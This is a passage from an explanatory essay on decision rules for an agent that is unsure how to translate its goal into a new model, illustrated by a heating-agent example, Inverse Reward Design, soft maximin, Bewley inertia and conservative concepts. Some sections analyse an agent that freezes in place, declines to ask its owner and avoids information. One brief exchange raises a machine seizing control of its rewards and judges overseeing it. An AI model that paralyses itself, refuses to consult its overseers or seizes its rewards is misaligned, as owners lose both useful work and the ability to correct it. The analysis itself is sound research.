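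Otherwise the rule can be silly. Savage imagines an even-money bet, proposed in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Wrongly accepting the bet and wrongly refusing it carry equal regret, so the rule recommends tossing a coin, even though most people would have happily bet against obsolescence.

Savage also retells an example, due to Herman Rubin, in which the minimax rule slightly improves the worst case but does much worse elsewhere. A statistician must estimate the chance of a "yes" from a large number of yes-or-no trials and is penalised by the square of the error. The ordinary estimate is the observed proportion, and the minimax estimate moves that proportion slightly towards one half. With about 100,000 trials, the ordinary estimate's largest expected penalty is only about 0.6% higher than the minimax estimate's, and the ordinary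 estimate does better whenever the true chance is more than 0.04 away from one half. In the warm room example, maximin would choose draught-proofing over a new device that scored 50 under A and 1.9 under B, because draught-proofing scores 0.1 more under B. In the preface to the later edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### A lottery that beats draught-proofing

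No set of weights makes draught-proofing the best plan on average, so it is odd that maximin selects it. The explanation is that the table leaves out mixtures. Wald lets the decision-maker choose at random, and Savage illustrates the idea with somebody in a rental library who tosses a coin to decide between two detective stories. Suppose the heating agent chooses gentle heating with probability 5/7 and the radiant panels with probability 2/7. Its expected utilities are

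$$\text{A: } \tfrac57(5) + \tfrac27(-4) = \tfrac{17}{7}, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac57(1) + \tfrac27(6) = \tfrac{17}{7}.$$

Since 17/7 is about 2.43, the lottery is better than draught-proofing under both candidates. If the agent has many evenings to plan for, it can get the same average without randomness by using gentle heating on five of every seven evenings and the panels on the other two.

No mixture guarantees more than 17/7. Wald showed that, under general conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice on average for some prior, which he called the *least favourable* one. Here the least favourable weights are 5/14 on A and 9/14 on B. At those weights, gentle heating and the panels both average 17/7 and every other plan averages less, so no mixture can average more. Maximin therefore reintroduces weights, but they depend on the equipment, not on what the owner meant. If better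 panels scored 8 under B, the least favourable weight on A would rise from 36% to 44%.

Lotteries don't help an agent that minimises regret in this example. With equal weights, gentle heating has a mean regret of 5 and every other plan's is higher, so any mixture that includes another plan has regret above 5 under at least one candidate.

### The axiom that maximin weakens

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, apply maximin to a person who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution. The person considers a set of distributions and rates each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms, most of which standard expected utility theory shares.

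The exception is the *independence* axiom. It requires that if you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third option. A maximin agent violates this axiom. It prefers draught-proofing (worst case 2) to gentle heating (worst case 1). But if a fair coin will replace either plan with the panels when it lands heads, the preference reverses:

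| Option | A | B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught-proofing or panels, even chances | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Gentle heating or panels, even chances | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Draught-proofing or nothing, even chances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle heating or nothing, even chances | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The panels do badly under A, where gentle heating does well, so the two make a good hedge. Doing nothing scores the same under both candidates, so it can't hedge anything, and mixing it in leaves the original preference unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with *certainty-independence*, which requires preferences to stay the same after mixing only when the third option has the same result in every state. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either of them.

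A defender of maximin will say that hedging is sensible when nobody knows the weights. A critic will reply that if the coin lands tails, the panels are no longer a possibility, so it is strange for them to affect which plan the agent wants in that case. This disagreement matters a good deal once the agent acts in stages.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also assumes one utility function for all states, so the worst state is the one with the lowest utility. A translating agent has a utility function for each translation, and nothing in the theorem implies that, for the heating agent, a utility of 2 under A is as good as a utility of 2 under B.

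But their rule is more flexible than plain maximin. It becomes averaging when the set contains one distribution, and maximin across the candidates when the set contains all of them. Designers who are confident only that A's weight lies between 30% and 70% could use that range. The lowest mean is then 2.2 for gentle heating and 2 for draught-proofing, so the agent chooses gentle heating without a lottery.

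### Units and zero points

Changing the scale of column B, which leaves its preferences as they were, changes what both rules recommend:

| Change to column B | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | draught-proofing | gentle heating |
| Add 4 | gentle heating | gentle heating |
| Multiply by 3 | gentle heating | draught-proofing |

Adding 4 to column B gives gentle heating a score of 5 under both candidates, so its worst case is better than draught-proofing's 2. If we add more than 11, the agent runs the furnace. Column B is then so high that the worst case is nearly always under A, so A determines the choice under maximin, as it did under free choice. Adding a constant to a candidate's scores doesn't affect regret, because it raises the best plan's score as much as every other plan's.

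Tripling B's scores gives gentle heating 5 and 3, so its worst case is again better than draught-proofing's. It also raises gentle heating's regret under B to 15, while draught-proofing's largest regret rises only to 12. Minimax regret therefore needs the candidates to share a unit, as averaging does, and maximin needs them to share both a unit and a zero point.

Because regret is measured from each candidate's best plan, adding a plan that the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent could also switch on powerful overhead heaters that score −20 under A and 12 under B. It would reject them because their regret under A is 30, but they raise the best score under B from 6 to 12. The largest regret is then 11 for gentle heating and 10 for draught-proofing, so an agent choosing among the single plans switches to draught-proofing. The statistician Herman Chernoff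 objected to this kind of reversal, and Savage compared it to telling a butcher that you will have duck instead of chicken, now that you see he has geese. Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, and that it is only a rule of thumb for when "best" is too hard to define. Maximin avoids this problem, since the overhead heaters don't change the worst case of any other plan.

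### Inverse Reward Design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tested worst-case planning on simulated robots. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to walk to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, for which the function has no sensible value. If the robot takes the function literally, it may walk straight through the lava.

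They treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and ask which true goals would have led her to write it for a world without lava. A goal is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain, and the probability of each goal is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the goal Alice wrote and $\tilde M$ is the training world she had in mind. The list $\tilde\phi$ contains the average amount of each feature that a robot pursuing $\tilde w$ would encounter in that world. The number $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions, $P(w)$ is the prior probability of the goal $w$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for how well the other functions she might have written would have served $w$.

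The training world has no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The formula multiplies the true weight on lava by this zero, so the evidence leaves the prior on that weight unchanged. This includes the prior probability that the goal treats lava as a disaster. Rob is left with a set of candidate goals that agree about grass and dirt but disagree about lava.

Averaging over this set would waste the information. If the prior is symmetric around zero, for example, the average weight on lava is zero, so a robot that averages would treat lava as neutral and walk across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several goals and choose the path with the best worst case across the sample.

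The test used grid maps, which were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in testing. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. One version closely resembles the warm room. The robot has two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training, so Alice's function fits goals that rely on either sensor. On the test maps, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors recognise.

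In both simple versions, the cautious robots did much better than the literal ones. The researchers then replaced the robot's direct measurements of terrain type with 50 raw numbers for each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when Alice's function was a simple formula over those numbers. All the methods did worse when the function relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer Alice's goals from behaviour on squares the program had already sorted, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be. The maps were small and artificial, and the goals simply added up features. The researchers also warn that the method can't be expected to work if the robot's set of possible goals includes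 nothing close to the true one.

### Whole plans, single steps and reference points

A robot that walks many steps can apply maximin in two ways. It can find the one goal that makes the whole path look worst, or it can find the worst goal for each step separately and add up the results. The stepwise method is more cautious, because a different goal can be the worst at each step. A week in the warm room shows the difference:

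| Plan for seven evenings | Worst case for the whole week | Sum of each evening's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle heating five times, panels twice | 17 | −3 |
| Draught-proofing every evening | 14 | 14 |

The mixed week is better when judged as a whole but worse when judged evening by evening, because then a good evening under B can't make up for a bad one under A.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise method much more reliable on their maps, and suspected that their sampling of goals was the reason. Under the stepwise method, the robot avoids lava if any sampled goal gives it a low score. Judging whole paths produces the same caution only if a single sampled goal gives the lowest score to every kind of terrain. Sampling also makes the robot's caution depend on how many goals it draws, since each extra goal can lower a plan's worst-case score but never raise it.

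They also ran into the zero-point problem. "Rewards need a reference point," they write, and they show how much it affects the agent's choice. If we shift every goal's scale so that a particular plan scores 0, a maximin agent will choose that plan unless another plan beats it under every candidate. In the warm room, if the furnace scores 0, every other plan scores below 0 under A, so the agent runs the furnace. The agent likewise chooses the panels, gentle heating or draught-proofing when that plan is the reference point. Doing nothing is the only plan it does not choose when that plan is the reference point, because gentle heating and draught-proofing are better under both candidates.

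The researchers compared three reference points:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the goals disagree strongly.
- **The average features from training.** The robot tries to do roughly what it would have done in the training world.
- **The total reward available under each goal.** This is $\log \int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ over all paths $\xi$, a smoothed version of the best path's reward. Applied to the five plans in the warm room, the same formula gives 10.01 for A and 6.03 for B, so the result is almost the same as minimax regret.

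The training average worked best. The paper suggests this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar path usually existed, and that the right choice probably varies with the situation.

The researchers also concede that the robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. It would avoid a square containing a giant pot of gold as it avoids lava, because the gold is just as unfamiliar and some of the goals that fit Alice's function give it a terrible score. They expect asking the designer further questions to be the key to solving this.

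### A candidate that forbids everything

The pot of gold is a mild case of a more serious problem. Suppose none of the equipment in the warm room existed when the owner gave the instruction. A third candidate, N, counts any use of unfamiliar equipment as a harm that outweighs the warmth it provides. N fits every past case as well as A and B do, because those cases never involved the equipment. N gives every action −1 and doing nothing 0.

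Every action now has a worst case of −1 or lower, so a maximin agent does nothing. Lotteries don't help, since any chance of acting brings the expected utility under N below 0. Even if N gave every action a utility of just −0.001, the agent would still do nothing and miss the 5 that gentle heating scores under A.

Minimax regret is less fragile. Gentle heating has a regret of only 1 under N, so its maximum regret is still 5, and that of doing nothing is still 10. But if N gave −20 to every action except doing nothing, gentle heating's maximum regret would be 20, and doing nothing would have the lowest maximum regret of the single plans.

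Longer lists are more likely to contain such candidates. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that for an agent with dozens of objectives, every possible action will usually be bad for at least one of them. If doing nothing is an option, an agent following strict maximin will therefore choose it most of the time.

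One reply is to remove implausible candidates. Savage describes a version of minimax regret for a group whose members disagree, in which the group picks the act that keeps every member's expected loss small. He calls this rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. He says an investigator applying the rule should leave out opinions that colleagues would agree are absurd.

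Trimming the list can remove candidates that fit the old goal badly. But N fits perfectly, so excluding it requires a judgement that owners rarely mean such a thing, which amounts to giving it a weight. Under maximin that judgement is also all or nothing, because a candidate just inside the boundary may determine the decision while one just outside has no influence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of distributions offer a more gradual remedy. Suppose the designers limit N's weight to at most 5% and let A's share of the rest vary between 30% and 70%. Gentle heating's lowest mean is then 0.95 × 2.2 − 0.05 = 2.04, so the agent acts. If every action scored −50 under N, the same sum would be −0.41 and the agent would not act. Whether that is the right result may depend on whether N's strong objection is real or only reflects how somebody wrote N down.

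### Soft maximin

Smith and colleagues want to keep most of maximin's caution without the paralysis. They pass each objective's score $x$ through a curve that exaggerates losses and compresses gains, and then add up the results. Their most successful curve was

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - \exp(-cx) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. In the warm room, with $c = 1$, the totals are:

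| Plan | A and B | A, B and N |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Furnace | −400.0 | −401.7 |
| Radiant panels | −51.7 | −53.4 |
| Gentle heating | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Draught-proofing | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses gentle heating with or without N. But adding a second candidate with N's scores would lower gentle heating's total to about −0.95, and the agent would do nothing. The same would happen with N alone if its score for every action were −2. Soft maximin therefore raises the amount of opposition needed to stop the agent, by an amount that depends on the units. It also brings back the counting problem, since two copies of N have more influence than one.

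The curve has a special point at 0, so the agent needs a meaningful zero for each objective. Smith and colleagues define it as the value of taking no action. They also write that designers could specify the scaling factors or have the agent learn them, though they left every factor at 1 in their experiments.

They tested the curves in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent must reach a goal beyond some doors. Walking around takes ten moves, going straight through and leaving the doors open takes six, and going through and closing them takes eight. The penalty for leaving a door open is 10, so the intended behaviour is the eight-move route. They report that agents with the curve above learned faster than agents with the best earlier method. However, each world has only two objectives, so the experiments don't show whether the method prevents paralysis when there are dozens.

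### Abandoning a good plan

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it makes a plan and later wants to abandon it, although everything has gone as it expected. Suppose the maximin agent plans its week as five evenings of gentle heating followed by two of the panels, for a guaranteed total of 17. On the sixth evening it reconsiders, looking only at the two evenings left. Over those evenings the panels would score −8 under A, while draught-proofing would score 4 under both candidates, so it switches to draught-proofing. It ends the week with 29 under A and 9 under B. Its worst case of 9 is lower than both the 17 it planned and the 14 it could have had by draught-proofing all week.

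The agent can avoid this by committing to a plan at the start, or by adding up the whole week every time it reconsiders. But if it adds up the week, its best choice tonight depends on what it did on Monday, and somebody has to decide when the total starts.

The one-evening lottery has the same problem. Once the agent has drawn a result, the guarantee of 17/7 no longer holds. The worst case is −4 for the panels and 1 for gentle heating, but 2 for draught-proofing, so the agent switches to draught-proofing whichever it draws. The lottery helps only if the agent can't go back on the result. An averaging agent with the least favourable weights avoids this problem because it rates gentle heating and the panels equally, so it has no reason to overturn either result.

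Minimax regret can also lead an agent to undo its own decisions. Savage imagines Peter and Paul, who must jointly bet on whether a majority of a large electorate voted for or against some issue. Peter is certain that 55% voted for it, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They may first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Under the rule, they agree in advance to bet on whichever side wins the sample. Each accepts because he thinks the chance that the sample will mislead them is only about 0.0008. But when they see the sample, one of them will believe it is a freak accident and will want to break the agreement. If they applied the rule again at that point, they would ignore the sample and toss a coin, since neither has changed his mind. Savage thought this a serious objection, especially when nobody has consulted the members of the group, because people can't be expected to keep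 agreements they never made. An agent with several candidate translations has no agreement among them to rely on either, so it must hold to the original plan itself.

### Declining free information

An agent that expects to abandon its plans has a reason to avoid information. Suppose a sealed machine could draw the lottery and run either gentle heating or the panels without telling the agent which. The agent would have its guaranteed 17/7. If the machine announced the result while the agent could still change the plan, the agent would switch to draught-proofing and get 2. It would therefore give up as much as 3/7 of a unit of utility to avoid hearing the result.

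A maximin agent can also decline information simply because nothing it could learn would improve the worst case. Savage's example is a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 99% of the time:

| Plan | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
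| Throw it away | −1 | −1 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 |
| Test it, and use it if it passes | −1.09 | 0.98 |

The test makes the worst case slightly worse, so the person throws the ladder away without testing it. Even a perfect test could not improve on the worst case of −1, so the person would pay nothing for one. Savage thought this absurd, so he called the version of Wald's rule that ignores regret "utterly untenable for statistics". An agent that minimises its largest regret tests the ladder, because that regret is 0.09 for testing it, 2 for throwing it away and 9 for using it.

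In another of his examples, somebody holds three coins but doesn't know whether they are one penny and two dimes or the reverse. The person must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin costs 1. The person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives 20 if it is a dime. These amounts don't depend on any decision, so they cancel out of the regrets. Choosing a guess by tossing a fair coin has a largest expected regret of 4. Looking at one of the three coins at random and guessing the opposite kind is wrong one time in three, for an expected regret of 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so under minimax regret the person pays to look. Under maximin, the tax makes a penny the worst case whatever the person does, so they guess "penny" without looking.

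The heating agent does gain from information when its only candidates are A and B, because if the owner reliably told it which one to pursue, it would get 10 or 6 instead of a guaranteed 2. But when N is also a candidate, the agent is in the same position as the person with the ladder. No plan can score above 0 under N, and doing nothing already scores 0, so an answer from the owner can't improve the agent's worst case. If asking counts as an action, it scores −1 under N, so the agent won't ask.

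## Acting only where the translations agree

Maximin and minimax regret both compare scores under A with scores under B, so a change of unit can change what the agent does. An agent avoids such comparisons if it looks only at whether the candidate translations agree. But "acting where the translations agree" could mean at least three things:

- The *equal-value rule* restricts the agent to plans that have the same utility under every candidate.
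- The *agreement rule* lets the agent depart from the default only with a plan that every candidate rates above the default.
- The *shared-best rule* lets the agent act only if a single plan is the best one under every candidate.

These rules permit different plans in the warm room:

| Plan | A | B | Equal value | Above the default under both | Best under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | yes | – | no |
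| Furnace | 10 | −6 | no | no | no |
| Radiant panels | −4 | 6 | no | no | no |
| Gentle heating | 5 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Draught-proofing | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

The equal-value rule would also permit a plan that scored −8 under both candidates, because it requires only that the scores match. Whether they match depends on the scale. If we triple column B, draught-proofing scores 2 and 6 and no longer qualifies. The rule makes more sense for a goal that is simply met or not met, because no scale is involved. The agent then avoids situations in which the room is warm under one candidate but not the other. But a cold room full of cold people also passes this test, so the agent also needs to aim for a room that is warm under both.

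The shared-best rule makes the heating agent do nothing, because the furnace is best under A and the panels are best under B. Under this rule, buying equipment can also leave the owner worse off. If gentle heating were the only plan besides doing nothing, it would be best under both candidates and the agent would use it. If the owner then installed a furnace, gentle heating would no longer be best under A, and the agent would stop heating the room.

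The agreement rule permits gentle heating and draught-proofing. In supervaluationist terms, "better than doing nothing" is true of these plans on every sharpening. The rule compares each plan with doing nothing one column at a time, so multiplying a column by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes which plans pass. Of the earlier rules, only bargaining from a fixed disagreement point is also unaffected by these changes.

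But the agreement rule can't choose between the two plans it permits, because gentle heating is better under A and draught-proofing is better under B. The agent could choose between them by averaging, which selects gentle heating, or by maximin, which selects draught-proofing. Either method makes the choice depend on scale again, but this does less harm now because both plans are better than doing nothing whichever candidate is right. Multiplying each plan's two gains over the default, as in Nash bargaining, removes this dependence and favours gentle heating by 5 to 4.

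Designers also have to decide whether to apply the rule before or after a lottery. Suppose the agent runs the furnace with probability 0.4 and the panels with probability 0.6. The expected utility is 1.6 under A and 1.2 under B, so the lottery passes, although neither plan passes on its own. An agent that checks again after the draw will cancel whichever plan comes up.

### Bewley's inertia rule

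Economists have a theory of choice built on the same idea. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, published a paper that he had first circulated in 1986. It develops a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we don't. Standard theory assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bewley drops this assumption. He proves that someone who satisfies the remaining axioms behaves as if they had a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions, and prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

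$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[x] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

If the distributions in the set disagree, the person has no preference between the options, which is different from finding them equally good. A small improvement to one of two equally good plans would make you prefer it. But if you can't compare gentle heating with draught-proofing, raising draught-proofing's score to 2.1 under both candidates doesn't make you prefer it, because it is still worse under A.

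Since preferences no longer settle every choice, Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that a person stays with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. If we treat the candidate translations as the uncertain states and allow every possible weighting of them, his rule becomes the agreement rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use the same kind of set as Bewley, but they weaken independence to keep completeness, while he gives up completeness. Bewley's agent has no preference between gentle heating and draught-proofing. It still has none if a coin toss might replace whichever plan it chooses with the panels, whereas the maximin agent acquires a preference in that case.

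A smaller set of weights permits more plans. If A's weight could be anything between 40% and 55%, the furnace's mean would never fall below 0.4 and the panels' mean never below 0.5, so all four plans would beat doing nothing. A smaller set can also settle comparisons that were open. Gentle heating has a higher mean than draught-proofing whenever A's weight is above 25%, so an agent sure that the weight was above 25% would prefer gentle heating. But these extra judgements again depend on the units. If we triple column B, the furnace's mean falls to −6.8 when A's weight is 40%. Only plans that beat doing nothing at every possible weight do so whatever the units.

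Bewley writes that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality" but an extra assumption consistent with it. He counts people as rational if they do their best to further their own interests and values, and where a person has no preference between two options, neither choice is a mistake. He introduced the theory partly to explain behavior, such as why people with the same information often disagree about a decision but rarely offer to bet with each other on the results. According to Hill (2018), incomplete preferences have also proved valuable in later models of people who tend to stick to the status quo. The fact that people show inertia is a weak reason to build it into a machine, but a stronger reason is that it prevents a particular kind of loss.

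### Swaps that leave the agent worse off

Suppose the owner could also use a small fan heater, which would score 4 under A and 0.5 under B. Like gentle heating and draught-proofing, this is better than doing nothing under both candidates, so the agreement rule with a fixed default permits all three plans and doesn't restrict swaps among them.

Now imagine a *permissive* agent, which accepts any swap unless the new plan is worse under every candidate. It starts with gentle heating:

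| Plan | A | B | Why the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle heating | 5 | 1 | starting point |
| Draught-proofing | 2 | 2 | better under B |
| Fan heater | 4 | 0.5 | better under A |

The agent ends with a plan that is worse than its starting point under both candidates. It would then pay a small fee to return to gentle heating, which is better under both, and the sequence could begin again. Economists call this a *money pump*, and it is the usual argument against incomplete preferences.

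An inertial agent compares each offer with its current plan. Bewley points out that each newly chosen plan becomes the starting point for the next choice. Every swap the agent accepts must therefore raise its score under both candidates, so it can never return to an earlier plan or end with a plan that scores lower than an earlier one under either candidate. If it starts with gentle heating, it refuses both other plans.

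But the plan this agent ends up with depends on its starting point and the order of the offers. If it starts by doing nothing and is offered draught-proofing first, it accepts that and refuses everything else. If it is offered gentle heating first, it keeps that. If it is offered the fan heater first, it accepts, later refuses draught-proofing, and switches to gentle heating if offered it. Two copies of the same agent in identical houses could settle on different plans, and neither would agree to change. Bewley accepts this. He says that the theory can't predict a person's decision from their preferences, and suspects that this indeterminacy is a real feature of economic life.

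Whoever writes a translating agent's list of plans has some of the influence that the agent had under free choice. The influence is smaller because an agent that starts by doing nothing cannot end up with a plan worse than doing nothing, whatever order the plans are listed in.

### Gains that a cautious agent gives up

Inertia also has a cost, which *Why Not Subagents?* describes with two people ordering pizza. John and David share a pizza, and from time to time somebody offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both of them prefer the new topping. Their utilities are:

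| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John promises to allow the first swap and David the second. If one offer is more common than the other, they can make the promises depend on a random draw, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is that they sometimes have pepperoni when they would have had mushroom, which is better for both.

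The warm room has the same structure, where the fan heater corresponds to mushroom, gentle heating to pepperoni and draught-proofing to anchovy. Suppose the agent starts by doing nothing and receives two offers, each equally likely to be any of these three plans. It could follow inertia, or it could commit in advance to swapping the fan heater for draught-proofing and draught-proofing for gentle heating.

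| | Ends with gentle heating | Ends with draught-proofing | Ends with fan heater | Mean under A | Mean under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 3.78 | 1.22 |
| Commitment | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 3.89 | 1.28 |

Commitment is better under both candidates, so an agent following the agreement rule should commit. But the committed agent then has a complete ranking of the three plans: gentle heating, then draught-proofing, then the fan heater. An averaging agent would rank them the same way if it gave A any weight between 25% and about 43%. The committed agent has in effect decided roughly how much A counts, without learning anything about what the owner meant.

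*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that systems with incomplete preferences tend to become ordinary utility maximisers, reversing one of its writers' earlier claim that nothing pushes them to do so. It presents the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. The contract requires John and David to have similar beliefs about which offers will come, and assumes they plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade.

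The loss comes from applying inertia to offers that the agent could have foreseen. In Bewley's example, a person borrows against a future income that will be either 3 or 5, and thinks the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. They have a small chance of being offered insurance before the income arrives. If they ignore this chance, they might reasonably borrow 2. They will then refuse the insurance if it is offered, because it makes them worse off at a probability of 1/6. But if they had considered the offer at the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance. That plan is better at every probability in the range.

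His strictest version of inertia avoids this problem. It assumes that people choose a plan for everything they foresee, and that no alternative is better than that plan under every distribution. Inertia then applies only to complete surprises. That suits an agent that has just changed models, since it could not have made commitments about plans its old model couldn't describe. But with its new model, the agent can foresee a great deal. Designers who want it to keep respecting disagreement between A and B must either stop it from making such commitments or accept that it will sometimes miss improvements.

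### When the default is bad

So far, doing nothing has been harmless. The agreement rule gives very different results with other defaults:

| Default | A | B | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing in a cool room | 0 | 0 | gentle heating, draught-proofing |
| Do nothing after the boiler fails in midwinter | −8 | −8 | all four |
| Leave the furnace running | 10 | −6 | none |
| Leave the panels running | −4 | 6 | none |

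If the default is terrible under both candidates, almost any action improves on it, and the rule no longer protects the owner. In a freezing room, the furnace passes because its −6 is better than the default's −8. Gentle heating also passes, and by a wide margin under both candidates, but the rule doesn't require the agent to choose it.

A default that is good under one candidate can keep the agent from changing course, even when the default is bad under another. If the furnace is already running when the agent discovers that air temperature and comfort can diverge, no other plan matches the score of 10 that leaving it on gets under A. The agent will therefore leave the furnace on while everybody in the room shivers. It would do the same if the owner had switched the furnace on by mistake.

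These problems can combine. Suppose the boiler fails and an inertial agent happens to consider the furnace first. It accepts the furnace, which becomes its new starting point. No other plan beats the furnace under A, so the agent keeps it after the brief emergency ends, even though it is the worst plan under B.

The default isn't always clear, either. Bewley takes it to be whatever the person was already planning to do. For an agent that has run the heating for years, "doing nothing" might mean continuing its routine or switching everything off. A designer could choose a fixed fallback that is tolerable under every known candidate, such as the settings from the last evening when the air and the people were both warm. But in the example of the two identical rooms, no plan is acceptable under every candidate. Wherever the agent starts, moving is better under one translation and worse under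 the other, so it never moves, and whether it meets its goal depends on which room it started in.

### Conservative concepts

The agreement rule needs a list of candidates, but an agent that learns a goal from examples may never write one down. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a way to get a similar effect by learning a single, deliberately narrow concept. Suppose somebody has a kind of number in mind and answers "yes" for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" for 4, 14 and 28. Several concepts fit:

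| Concept | Simple? | Numbers it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | yes | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | fairly | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | slightly less | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | 4 |

A learner that looks for the simplest concept will choose the odd numbers, which include −1 and $9^{999}$. A *conservative* learner looks for a concept that is reasonably simple but includes as few things as possible, and might choose the primes from 3 to 19.

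This is closely related to the agreement rule. If we treat the top three rows as candidate translations, the numbers they all include are the seven primes. Adding the bottom row would leave only the four examples, and the learner could never accept anything new. Requiring candidates to be simple keeps ones like the bottom row off the list. Candidate N, which forbade all unfamiliar equipment, paralysed the maximin agent in the same way and would also paralyse an agent that follows the agreement rule.

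Arbital applies the idea to a machine that has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The machine's designers show it five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest concept that separates them, that concept may not exclude poison, because none of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the machine might still use ricin, and if they added ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the designers don't have to think of every poison. They only have to show the machine good burritos, none of which contain poison.

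The concept has to cover the causes of what the machine observes, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a photograph. Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because burritos are usually made that way, and would not build a burrito with molecular machinery. If an unusual step seemed much better on other grounds, the machine could flag it for a person to check.

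Training a classifier with a much heavier penalty for a wrong "yes" than for a wrong "no" captures part of the idea of a conservative concept, though a commenter on the page suggested that it captures all of it. The penalty applies only to the training cases. If the air and the people were both warm or both cold in all of them, a classifier that relied entirely on air temperature would never be penalised.

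Arbital acknowledges that conservatism doesn't solve the whole problem. It discusses an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simple concept might lead the AI to fill the world with microscopic pictures of smiles. A conservative concept would require real people experiencing pleasure, but the AI might still produce their smiles with heroin, since that is an existing way of causing them. A powerful planner might also search for the most extreme thing that the narrow concept still includes. Arbital considers treating anything as suspicious if it is the only permitted example with the property the planner is looking for, but warns that this may be circular, because every planned event is special in having been planned.

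### Christiano's objections

In a comment on the burrito problem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed that the machine should have a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make whatever is most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. The agent would then need no separate notion of conservatism. In the warm room example, if A and B have equal weight, a room with both warm air and comfortable people would certainly count as "warm", while a room with only one of these would count with a probability of one half. The agent would aim for both when it could. If no plan achieved both, it would choose the plan most likely to count as warm, whereas an agreement rule would make it hold back.

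Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches are equivalent. A machine shown fresh burritos labelled "yes" and stale ones labelled "no" might raise the probability of a "yes" by making a burrito fresher than any real one. The hypothesis that a burrito must not be too fresh would prevent this, but only if the machine had thought of it. He allowed that a machine that could think of many hypotheses, and satisfied all of them, might in effect be conservative. But he thought it might be easier to build conservatism directly into less capable machines.

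In a second comment, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, we hope the machine will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as we intended, and he felt hopeless about this. In the second, we define a burrito as whatever some process we can actually run would identify as one, given enough time, and we only need the machine not to make mistakes. He argued that designers don't have to add conservatism in the second situation, because a learner that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn high rewards by making only burritos that fit it.

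Yudkowsky replied that learning a narrow concept from examples seemed much easier than building a judge that could detect every poison. He also asked what would stop the machine from seizing control of its rewards or using a poison that the judge's makers didn't know about. Christiano thought the key question was how powerful the judge has to be. If the machine is judged only 1% of the time, the judge can use 50 times as many resources as the machine for each judgement and still use half as many overall. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the machine would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem in his approach.

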